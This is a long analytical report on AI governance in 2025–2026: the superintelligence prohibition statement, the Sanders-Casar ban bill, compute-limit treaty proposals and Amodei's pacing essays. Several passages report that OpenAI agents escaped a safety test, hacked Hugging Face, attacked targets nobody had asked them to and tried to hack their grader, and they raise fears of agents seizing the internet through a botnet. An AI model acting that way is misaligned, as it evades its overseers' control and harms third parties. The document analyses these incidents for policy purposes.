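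The two positions are compatible, since a person can want to ban something without knowing when it will arrive. But together they suggest that signing committed Zhang to little. He did not expect anything close to superintelligence within five years, so by his own forecast Z.ai could have kept releasing new models in that time without coming near the prohibited level. His doubts about the concept also make it unclear what he thought his company would eventually have to stop doing.

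A ban at such a distant level would somewhat help a company in Z.ai's position against its rivals, because the leaders would reach the limit first and have to wait while followers kept training and caught up. OpenAI had described Z.ai as a fast-rising rival in June 2025, and Altman had predicted that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. If both men's forecasts were sincere, Altman had more reason than Zhang to expect a prohibition to affect his work soon.

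Zhang's record is better evidence of his sincerity than his forecast is. In March 2024 he signed a statement from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing, which called for a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power or deceive their creators. Those limits are easier to relate to actual models than superintelligence is, and some could apply much sooner. Signing the 2025 call also carried some risk for him. His company had filed documents that April indicating plans to list on a Chinese stock exchange, and investors might reasonably ask why its chief executive wanted to prohibit the most advanced form of its product.

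In an interview with the founder of an investment platform, apparently from 2026, Zhang said that artificial general intelligence had been Zhipu's goal since its founding and that it spent on research mainly to keep its models at the leading edge. Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* has the transcript. Zhang thought AI might not be "an absolute crisis" and could even speed up human evolution.

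Pursuing general intelligence does not contradict a ban on superintelligence, at least on the definition Zhang discussed in the interview. There, a system counts as general if it matches the average person across a wide range of abilities, which is a much lower standard than surpassing everyone. The company divides the route into five levels:

1. learning and compressing knowledge
2. reasoning
3. self-learning
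4. rudimentary consciousness
5. full consciousness

Zhang placed current models around the middle of the third level. He did not mention the prohibition statement in the interview or name a level at which the company would stop and wait for scientific consensus and public support.

If he named one, it would be much better evidence than his signature that he accepts a limit on Z.ai. Self-learning would be an obvious place to start, because a model that directs its own learning could come close to the self-improving systems he agreed in Beijing should be banned. Pressing Chinese officials for such a rule would also require a sacrifice from him, particularly if Z.ai were ahead of its competitors at the time.

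## The silence and objections that met the 2025 prohibition statement

The heads of the largest labs mostly stayed silent about the prohibition statement. Nobody appears to have reported a direct public reply from Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Pichai, Nadella, Zuckerberg or Musk in the weeks after 22 October 2025. Other people objected that the statement did not define what it would ban, set no test for lifting the ban and named nobody to enforce it, and that an enforcer might become too powerful. In September 2026 two US lawmakers introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and they had to address the same objections in legal language.

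### What the labs said around the time of the launch

On the day of the launch, Nolan wrote in Fortune that Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were pursuing superintelligence. The article quoted three supporters of the statement, Max Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and the actor Stephen Fry, but nobody from the three companies. A missing quotation is weaker evidence of silence than a refusal to comment, because the reporter may not have asked.

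The executives also had less need to answer than in 2023. The prohibition statement had no addressee or start date, so they could ignore it without explaining why their engineers had not stopped work.

Some of the chief executives had recently been open about their plans. In a public letter in July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted to bring a personal version of it to everyone. In September, Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no models that could do things people cannot. Because both remarks came before the statement, they are evidence of what the two men wanted to build, not of what they thought about a ban.

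OpenAI came closer to an answer on 6 November 2025, when it wrote in a post called *AI progress and recommendations* that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. OpenAI did not present this as a reply to the statement. The signatories wanted to prohibit development, whereas OpenAI's rule would allow a company to build such a system and study it internally before release.

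Mustafa Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft AI, published an essay on "humanist superintelligence" the same day. He described advanced AI that would serve people, stay within limits and tend to specialise in particular fields, such as medicine. The essay introduced a new superintelligence team at Microsoft, which is enough to explain it, although the timing makes it look like a reply. The prohibition would not cover a system that surpassed doctors at diagnosis but not people in general, so Suleyman could have supported both the prohibition and the kind of AI he described.

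Several labs had already promised to stop development under some conditions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, collects three of these promises. Meta wrote in 2025 that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if a system became too dangerous for their safeguards. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. These commitments are unilateral, and in that respect go further than a signature on the prohibition statement. But each company decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough, while the statement would leave that decision to scientists and the public.

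### A system that excels at mathematics but fails at vision

The executives did not make any of the objections discussed below. Some executives may privately agree with one or more of them, but that is a guess.

Press coverage of the statement supports Dean Ball's point that a ban would need a legal definition. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described the ban's target as AI "vastly more capable than humans", without specifying how many tasks that covers.

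Nobody has an agreed list of all cognitive tasks, so whether the ban covers a system can depend on who writes the test. Suppose a lab builds a system that beats every human at mathematics and programming but fails at simple visual tasks, such as counting the overlapping shapes in a picture. The standard in the statement's preamble is "essentially all" cognitive tasks. If that means 95% of them, the ban doesn't cover the system when visual tasks make up more than 5% of the list. Under the press release's standard of "most" tasks, the system would qualify on a list of 60 mathematics and programming tasks and 40 visual ones, but not if those numbers were reversed.

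A system that has trouble with pictures could still be very dangerous. It could find flaws in other companies' software and do much of the programming needed to build its successor, which might not have that weakness. A prohibition that applied only to the successor would therefore start very late, possibly too late to prevent its creation.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute has since suggested wording that handles this case better, which Marcus (2026) quotes with approval in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Under it, developers could keep building narrow tools, and systems well below the current frontier in software development, cyber and autonomous capabilities. Anything with greater "combined intelligence, generality, and autonomy" would need approval. The system in the example is better than anyone at programming, so it could not use the exemption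 for weaker models, even though its vision is poor.

Aguirre's wording still requires someone to judge how far below the frontier is "significantly below". But regulators can test a model's programming ability against existing models, which is much easier than testing it against all humans on nearly everything. The objection is therefore strong against the 30-word statement but weaker against a prohibition in general.

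US lawmakers had also tried to define the term before the statement appeared. A bill that Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025 describes superintelligence by its autonomy, breadth and capacity to modify itself (Legisletter, *S. 2938*). The example system might be autonomous and able to modify itself but lack breadth, so that approach would leave the hard case open too.

### What would count as consensus and public support

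The signatories did not say how to judge whether there was scientific consensus or public buy-in. Critics could fear that the ban would never end, because some scientists will always disagree, while supporters could fear that a government would declare a consensus as soon as it wanted the technology.

One possible test is a survey of researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey of people who had published at top AI conferences. In it, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A regulator could repeat the question and require that share to fall below an agreed level. But the choice of respondents would matter a lot, because many of the best-informed researchers work for companies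 that would profit from a positive answer.

Aguirre's wording replaces consensus with a requirement that a developer show "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that it has sufficient alignment, control and oversight. Marcus likes this wording because it gives companies a definite goal. It also leaves out public buy-in, so a system could pass even if most of the public opposed it.

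Supporters of the statement differ on what standard of safety they have in mind. Bengio said at the launch that scientists must work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", including through misuse. This standard is far stricter than showing that a system is controllable, because people can misuse a system that its owner controls perfectly.

### The organisers' poll

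The Future of Life Institute's poll is the only measure of public opinion that accompanied the statement. The institute surveyed 2,000 US adults, according to the Guardian. For a random sample of that size, a result of 64% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so chance alone cannot explain the main findings. Question wording is a more likely source of error.

| Result | Share of US adults |
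|---|---|
| Want robust regulation of advanced AI | 73% |
| Think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is safe and controllable | 64% |
| Support the current state of unregulated development | 5% |

The institute's press release gives the condition behind the 64% figure as scientific agreement that the technology is safe, while Nolan's article gives it as proof. Agreement is a lower standard, so people might answer the two questions differently. Few people would say they want companies to build a powerful technology before it is safe, so either wording probably gets more support than a question that also mentioned a drawback of waiting, such as slower medical research.

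Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which is more than the poll supports. That figure appears to be everyone except the 5% who supported unregulated development, so it would include people with no opinion and people who want a fast but regulated race.

The Future of Life Institute's October newsletter reported another US poll, in which nearly 70% of voters, and the same share of Republicans, thought oversight of AI companies was extremely or very important. This supports the institute's claim that concern about AI crosses party lines. It is not evidence of support for a prohibition, because voters can want oversight without wanting a ban.

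### How inspectors could enforce a prohibition

Critics also doubted that anyone could enforce a ban. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* summarises an article that made the general argument from competition, comparing a US ban to "unilateral disarmament", and argued that a government can no more outlaw computational reasoning than mathematics. The comparison with mathematics leaves out the hardware. A company needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips to train a frontier model, which inspectors can count.

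Scher and colleagues base their design on this. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they wrote their plan partly to describe what the prohibition in the statement could look like in practice. A coalition led by the United States and China would do the following:

- Ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller ones alone.
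- Locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory.
- Allow no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.
- Restrict research that would make AI more capable or help people evade the inspectors.

An H100 can do roughly 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, and about half that in sustained use. A cluster at the 16-chip limit would therefore do about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second and need around two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so somebody with a permitted cluster could not easily carry out a banned run in secret. But the same cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so the rule on monitored runs would be much easier to break.

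Better algorithms would weaken this compute limit too. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the proposed maximum. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as estimated, a legal run could match it after about 15 months, and could match a run of 10^26 FLOP, the scale of the largest in 2025, after a little over four years. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research, which is the most intrusive part of their plan. New training methods are harder to track than chips because they can fit in a short document.

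Scher and colleagues think that their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that the political will does not exist. They estimate that a US halt alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese halt without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years. They warn that new ways of developing AI could make the agreement less effective. So the objection that no body could enforce a ban is too strong, but no existing body has the access to chips and research that enforcement would require.

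### Who would control the enforcer

A body that can inspect every large data centre and forbid research would have a lot of power. In Scher and colleagues' plan, an Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the council can change the rules quickly. Two foreign governments would then decide which models a company in France or India could train.

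Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, expose sensitive information to inspectors and give up the US lead in AI. They argue that the present course is worse, since governments or companies could use very capable AI for mass surveillance and propaganda, and a superintelligence that nobody controlled could take power from everyone. Under their agreement, the United States and China would verify compliance independently, so neither would have to trust the other's inspectors.

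That reply is convincing about superintelligence, because nobody can use it to rule over others if nobody has it. It is less convincing about the weaker AI that would remain legal, because the governments in charge of inspections could favour their own companies or use what they learned about foreign ones. Inspections between two rivals protect them from each other but do little for everyone else. It would help to give smaller countries a right of appeal, or to set a date on which the agreement expires unless members renew it.

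### The Sanders and Casar bill

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, drafted a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres. The draft quotes both the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and its prohibition statement as reasons for the law (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). In August he wrote to the AI companies to call for a pause, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). He cited incidents in which AI models had escaped their developers' control and research in which people had used AI to create new viruses.

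On 3 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the announcement referred to OpenAI agents that had broken out of a safety test and hacked the company Hugging Face. The bill, which they introduced on 23 September, combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI.

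| Part of the bill | Terms |
|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Nobody may build or deploy superintelligence |
| Precursor traits | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six listed traits |
| Pause | Stops work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, starting at once |
| End of the pause | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules |
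| After the pause | Companies need a charter, must submit plans before development and need approval before release |
| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| Other countries | The United States must seek international agreements to ban superintelligence |

These terms come from Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and the sponsors' summary and a critique of the bill, both discussed below.

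The bill is stricter than the prohibition statement because it sets no condition for lifting the ban. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who told the Senate in 2023 that the United States needed an AI agency, opposes it partly for this reason. He could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but called a permanent ban by one country too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He also thought that the sponsors underestimated how hard it is to measure AI's abilities and that authoritarians could exploit the rules.

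Congress could still repeal the ban, and a repeal vote would arguably test public buy-in better than a poll. But it would be a poor test of scientific consensus, and it would represent only one country.

### How the bill treats the hard case

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of artificial superintelligence between announcing their bill and introducing it. Their summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. The bill they introduced three weeks later covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan. Both versions also cover a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

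The newer definition is narrower, but the list of precursor traits widens what the rule covers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) gives the first trait as a system's capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans and modifying its own functions. The table applies each rule to the system that beats everyone at mathematics and programming but fails at simple visual tasks.

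| Rule | Would it prohibit the system? |
|---|---|
| Prohibition statement, preamble | No, unless visual tasks are a tiny share of the total |
| Prohibition statement, press release | Depends on the list of tasks |
| Aguirre's wording | Yes, until the developer demonstrates adequate control |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Yes, if training took more than 10^24 FLOP |
| Bill, early summary | Probably, since mathematics and programming include a broad range of tasks |
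| Bill as introduced, definition of superintelligence | Depends on the list of tasks, unless it could disempower humanity |
| Bill as introduced, precursor traits | Almost certainly, because it could automate much of AI research |

The precursor traits would still cover a dangerous system that has one odd weakness, but they may also cover products already on the market. The libertarian magazine Reason points out that the sponsors described current models as able to automate research and hack into computers, both listed traits. If the sponsors are right, companies would have to give up those models once the law took effect. Reason is generally hostile to regulation, but this criticism follows from the sponsors' own words.

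The criminal penalties add to the difficulty because they cover reckless as well as deliberate violations. Managers who approved a large training run, knowing that a banned trait might appear, could face prosecution for a result they did not intend. A safer rule for both sides would let a developer report the trait promptly and then remove it or delete the model under supervision. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would already supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

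The pause has a clearer trigger, a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, which is ten times Scher and colleagues' limit and a tenth of the size of the largest runs of 2025. When the pause ends depends on politics. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving the department understaffed, or fill the department with allies who would hand out charters freely. The bill's board of independent experts only gives advice, so the worry about who controls the enforcer applies to this bill as much as to an international agreement.

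### What the executives said about the bill

None of Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Pichai, Nadella, Suleyman, Zuckerberg, Musk or Zhang appears to have responded publicly to the bill. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, names Amodei, Altman and Musk as tech leaders at odds with President Trump, who had resisted calls for more government oversight. But they could want more oversight than Trump does and still oppose a permanent ban and long prison sentences.

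Casar said that some people, including in the tech industry, had objected to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. He did not name them, so his remark cannot be treated as any executive's answer. He criticised the labs' voluntary commitments because each company sets them according to its own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry".

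Some of the labs' employees did take a position. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, issued statements supporting the bill. Scholz said he was not speaking for his employer. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

The executives may have seen little reason to use their political influence on the bill, because it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. A narrower version could be harder to ignore. In November 2026 Casar proposed a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. He thought some Republicans might support it. The current bill mentions the term once and does not define it, so a new bill would have to specify how much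 of the research AI may do. If a lab's models already write code for the next generation, that limit could apply to the lab long before anyone agreed that superintelligence had arrived.

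## The slower pace that executives endorsed in 2026, compared with a pause

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed it on 12 September 2026. By December the visible results were a few short delays at OpenAI and Anthropic, and no common limit on speed was in force.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compared pacing to flattening a curve, with development going faster when security is good and slower when institutions cannot cope. Leicht thought a pause would be a blunder if labs later resumed in a worse position, but also wrote of pacing that "no one knows what that means". Amodei's two essays on pacing provide some of the detail.

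### The petition of July 2026

Amodei took the phrase from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that employees of frontier labs published on 28 July. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing.

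The signatories wanted the means to slow down later, but Nolan reported that they did not ask any company to slow down then. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told her that "they don't want a pause". A chief executive could therefore sign the petition without changing a training schedule, as with the extinction statement, although the petition, unlike the statement, asked someone in particular to do something.

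The petition opened with 1,171 names and had 1,273 verified ones by 30 July, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). Amodei signed it, but Altman probably did not. The 20 signatories the organisers display first include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, but not Altman, and Nolan named Pachocki as the prominent signatory from OpenAI. The organisers and reporters would almost certainly have put Altman's name first if they had it. He did express general support for pacing to reporters the day after the petition came out.

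John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said in a comment with his signature that he hoped the labs would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

### Amodei's September essay

Two developments had convinced Amodei that AI companies must slow down. One was recursive self-improvement, which he thought companies should pursue very carefully, "if at all". He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors.

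The other was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wanted every frontier lab to act as if its own agents had carried out the attack.

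Better isolation of test systems might have prevented the Hugging Face attack without any slowdown, so the incident supports a slower pace only when combined with the first concern. For example, if containment takes a year to fix and agents become able to cause a catastrophe in six months, the fix would come too late.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. They check that the lab keeps its safety promises, report incidents and assess the training process as well as finished models.
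2. **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Governments have to help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. That step makes the second credible, because a lab has more reason to trust a rival's promise if an outsider can read the rival's records. The first step does not slow development by itself, because an evaluator with access to a training run has no power to stop the run.

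### How much time a lead over China can buy

Amodei also set a limit on how far democracies should slow down without China. In a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), he wrote that pacing "will be limited by the lead" that US companies hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If democracies slowed by more than that lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

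According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the second essay, his own estimate of the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Suppose Chinese labs keep advancing at full speed while American labs advance at a fraction r of that speed. The American labs then lose 1 − r months of lead every month, so a lead of L months lasts L / (1 − r) months.

| Speed of American labs | A 6-month lead lasts | A 12-month lead lasts |
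|---|---|---|
| 90% of full speed | 5 years | 10 years |
| 75% | 2 years | 4 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 2 years |
| Complete halt | 6 months | 1 year |

A six-month halt uses up as much of the lead as two years at three-quarters speed. Amodei's limit is therefore no reason to prefer pacing to a pause that uses up the same amount of the lead. The better argument for pacing is that researchers would keep getting stronger models to study, which they would not during a halt.

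The limit also conflicts with the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain for alignment research. No matter how democracies spread the slowdown, they cannot delay dangerous levels of capability by more than their lead, so a lead of 6 to 12 months allows a delay of one year at most. A second year would require a longer lead, perhaps through tighter controls on chip exports, or a slowdown in China as well. This calculation underestimates the possible delay to the extent that Chinese labs depend on copying American ones.

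### How the other executives responded

Musk, Altman and Hassabis all replied on the day the essay appeared. Berkowitz gives the times, in US Eastern Time.

| Time on 12 September | Executive | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Amodei | Publishes the essay |
| 11 a.m. | Musk | "Dario is right" |
| 12:30 p.m. | Altman | Agrees "that we need to pace the frontier" |
| 7 p.m. | Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind | Calls the direction correct, but "the details need working through" |

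Musk was the only one of the four who had signed the pause letter in March 2023, so endorsing a slower pace in 2026 was a smaller change of position for him than for Altman, who had called part of the letter silly. Berkowitz was therefore wrong to write that Musk "had pointedly not joined previous industry-wide calls for any kind of slowdown".

None of the three replies included a speed, a date or a condition. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Altman told his staff OpenAI was considering slowing development. The day before, he had told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Postponing a share sale costs more than posting on social media, but it does not change the training schedule.

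Parekh reports that Satya Nadella was among those who agreed within hours and that Jensen Huang dissented. Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that labs train on, so he had a commercial interest in rapid growth. Berkowitz and Parekh do not list Zuckerberg or Suleyman among the supporters. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July petition, but he signed as an employee and could not commit Zuckerberg to anything.

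### The White House Accord

The Trump administration was hostile at first, and Parekh writes that Washington called the slowdown a hoax. But on 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business was formerly xAI. The administration had told its agencies to use "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, so the accord's title has little to do with the prohibition statement.

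*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised to set up internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the audits are to be independent and that the standards include protection against AI accessing systems it should not. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

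These promises are voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the signatories regard them as "morally binding" and that Congress may later turn them into law.

None of these terms limits how fast a company may develop AI, which explains how Nvidia could sign although its chief executive had disagreed with pacing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the bargain as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord could still help with verification. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the Accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

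The government had already shown that it could delay AI products without the companies' agreement. Nolan reported that, in the two months before the July petition, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Both measures restricted who could use finished models but left the labs free to train new ones.

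### The five principles of the November essay

Amodei published the second essay on 30 November, five weeks before Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans.

In it, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

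The first reason applies to a halt by democracies alone, but not to one that China joined. The second is a reason to keep a halt short, since a halt would only delay the benefits. Anthropic had written in June that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if its frontier rivals verifiably did the same. Amodei's position in November is compatible with that statement if he was rejecting a general halt but still accepted a brief one that outsiders could check.

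He then proposed a law with five elements, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh describes each of them:

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block releases and internal training |
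| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside each lab, with access like an employee's |
| Speed limit | A waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help improve the next one |
| Pacing the frontier | Capability thresholds that block training or deployment unless safety and security have kept up |

In September Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training", yet two of these principles would let an authority halt training at a particular company. For a lab whose safety work had fallen behind, the law would amount to a pause of no fixed length. The scheme is close to the coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett described in 2023, in which a developer halts after its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Under their proposal, though, other developers stop similar work too.

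### What a waiting period would do to self-improvement

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, Parekh reports, citing Reuters. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. During that time it will not use a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security work.

The wait limits how fast recursive self-improvement can go. If each model must wait 60 days before it helps build its successor, the process can produce at most about six successive models in a year. A 90-day wait allows four, and Anthropic's 14 days allows 26. The limit holds even if AI becomes able to design a successor in an afternoon.

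The amount of progress a lab would lose depends on how much its models contribute to research. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab finishes a new model every 90 days and its researchers use the previous one while they wait. The table shows the share of research progress they would lose in each cycle.

| Waiting period | If the new model makes research 30% faster | If the new model makes research twice as fast |
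|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4% | 8% |
| 60 days | 15% | 33% |
| 90 days | 23% | 50% |

Under the rule, labs would lose little progress while AI contributed only slightly to developing new models, and much more once each model greatly sped up work on the next, which is when Amodei thinks the danger is greatest. A fixed six-month pause would not adjust this way. At 14 days, however, the rule would have a small effect in either case.

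Lawmakers would also need to define "significantly more capable". Otherwise, a lab could train a series of slightly better models without triggering the wait. The exemption for safety work creates another gap, because a better method for training a model to follow instructions could count as alignment research and also make the model more useful. With a waiting period, lawmakers at least wouldn't have to specify how much of the research AI may do, as they would under Greg Casar's proposed "skinny bill".

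### What had slowed by December 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped or postponed some of their work by early December.

| Company | What stopped or slipped | When and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest deployment models | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Use of the unreleased prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack | Open-ended, from July |
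| OpenAI | Launch of the Astra model | Postponed in early September |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model for capability research | First 14 days after training |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve |

OpenAI's measures mostly responded to specific dangers. The company deactivated and encrypted the prototype, which it said it had never meant to release. It postponed Astra to strengthen the model's safeguards and meet a cybersecurity threshold, according to Gibson. The two-week halt covered only one form of training, and the chips were used for other work.

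Anthropic's delay comes closest to what the pause letter's signatories wanted. It postpones pretraining, the large initial run in which a model learns to predict text, and a pause would have blocked such a run from starting. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026).

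Anthropic's six-week delay is a little under a quarter of the six months in the pause letter, and no other company is waiting. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) pointed out that the delay covers pretraining rather than all of Anthropic's research and development. If the compute used in frontier runs keeps growing fivefold a year, it grows by about 20% in six weeks. Anthropic could recover part of the lost time by using a larger cluster in January.

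Transferring staff may slow the company more. Dozens of technical employees had already moved from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) teams to work on alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others were making the same move, including some of the most senior people in capabilities research. Parekh adds that Amodei described all these voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could reverse them without breaking a promise.

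Outsiders cannot yet measure the delay's effect, because the model would not have been ready by December anyway and Anthropic is the only source for the original November start date. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who had begun work by then, are better placed to check whether the delay was real.

Progress across the industry had apparently not slowed by November. In his essay that month, eleven weeks after he called for a slower pace, Amodei wrote that "everything is happening faster", though this is one executive's impression rather than a measurement.

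### Pacing compared with the two calls to stop

| | Pause letter | Prohibition statement | Amodei's pacing proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Training runs and releases that fail a test; capability research with a new model during the wait |
| What triggers it | Nothing further; labs stop at once | A system that would count as superintelligence | A significantly more capable model, or a threshold crossed before safety has caught up |
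| What ends it | At least six months pass | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | The wait ends, or safety catches up |
| Who verifies | Nobody named, though the pause must be verifiable | Nobody named | Embedded evaluators and licensed testers |
| Who enforces | The labs, then governments | Nobody named | Each lab for now; the government under the proposed law |
| Other countries | All key actors stop | No separate rule | Democracies slow by no more than their lead and seek an agreement with China |

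Pacing differs from a pause mainly in letting training continue by default. Amodei's law would let training continue until a model failed a test or crossed a threshold too early, whereas the pause letter would have stopped training even if no one had found a fault in any model. A weak regulator would therefore make his law ineffective but would have mattered less to a pause with a clear limit.

A pause is also easier to check than a slower pace. Under a pause, an inspector has to find out whether a company is carrying out a training run above a certain size. To enforce Amodei's fifth principle, the inspector must judge whether safety has improved as much as capability, and researchers have no common unit for measuring the two.

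In other respects, pacing covers more than the pause letter did. Altman objected in 2023 that the letter left out the work OpenAI was doing on top of GPT-4. Amodei's proposed law would cover a model's internal use as well as its training and release, so a lab could not avoid the law by keeping a powerful model to itself.

The proposed law also resembles the prohibition statement in that a developer would have to satisfy outsiders before training or deploying a sufficiently capable model. Max Tegmark wanted something similar when he compared AI regulation to the approval of medicines. But the law would require approval for each model separately, so labs could reach superintelligence through a series of approved steps. None of the five principles requires public consent to building superintelligence.

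### Whether pacing would protect the leading labs

On the night of 12 September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote in a post quoted by Berkowitz, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

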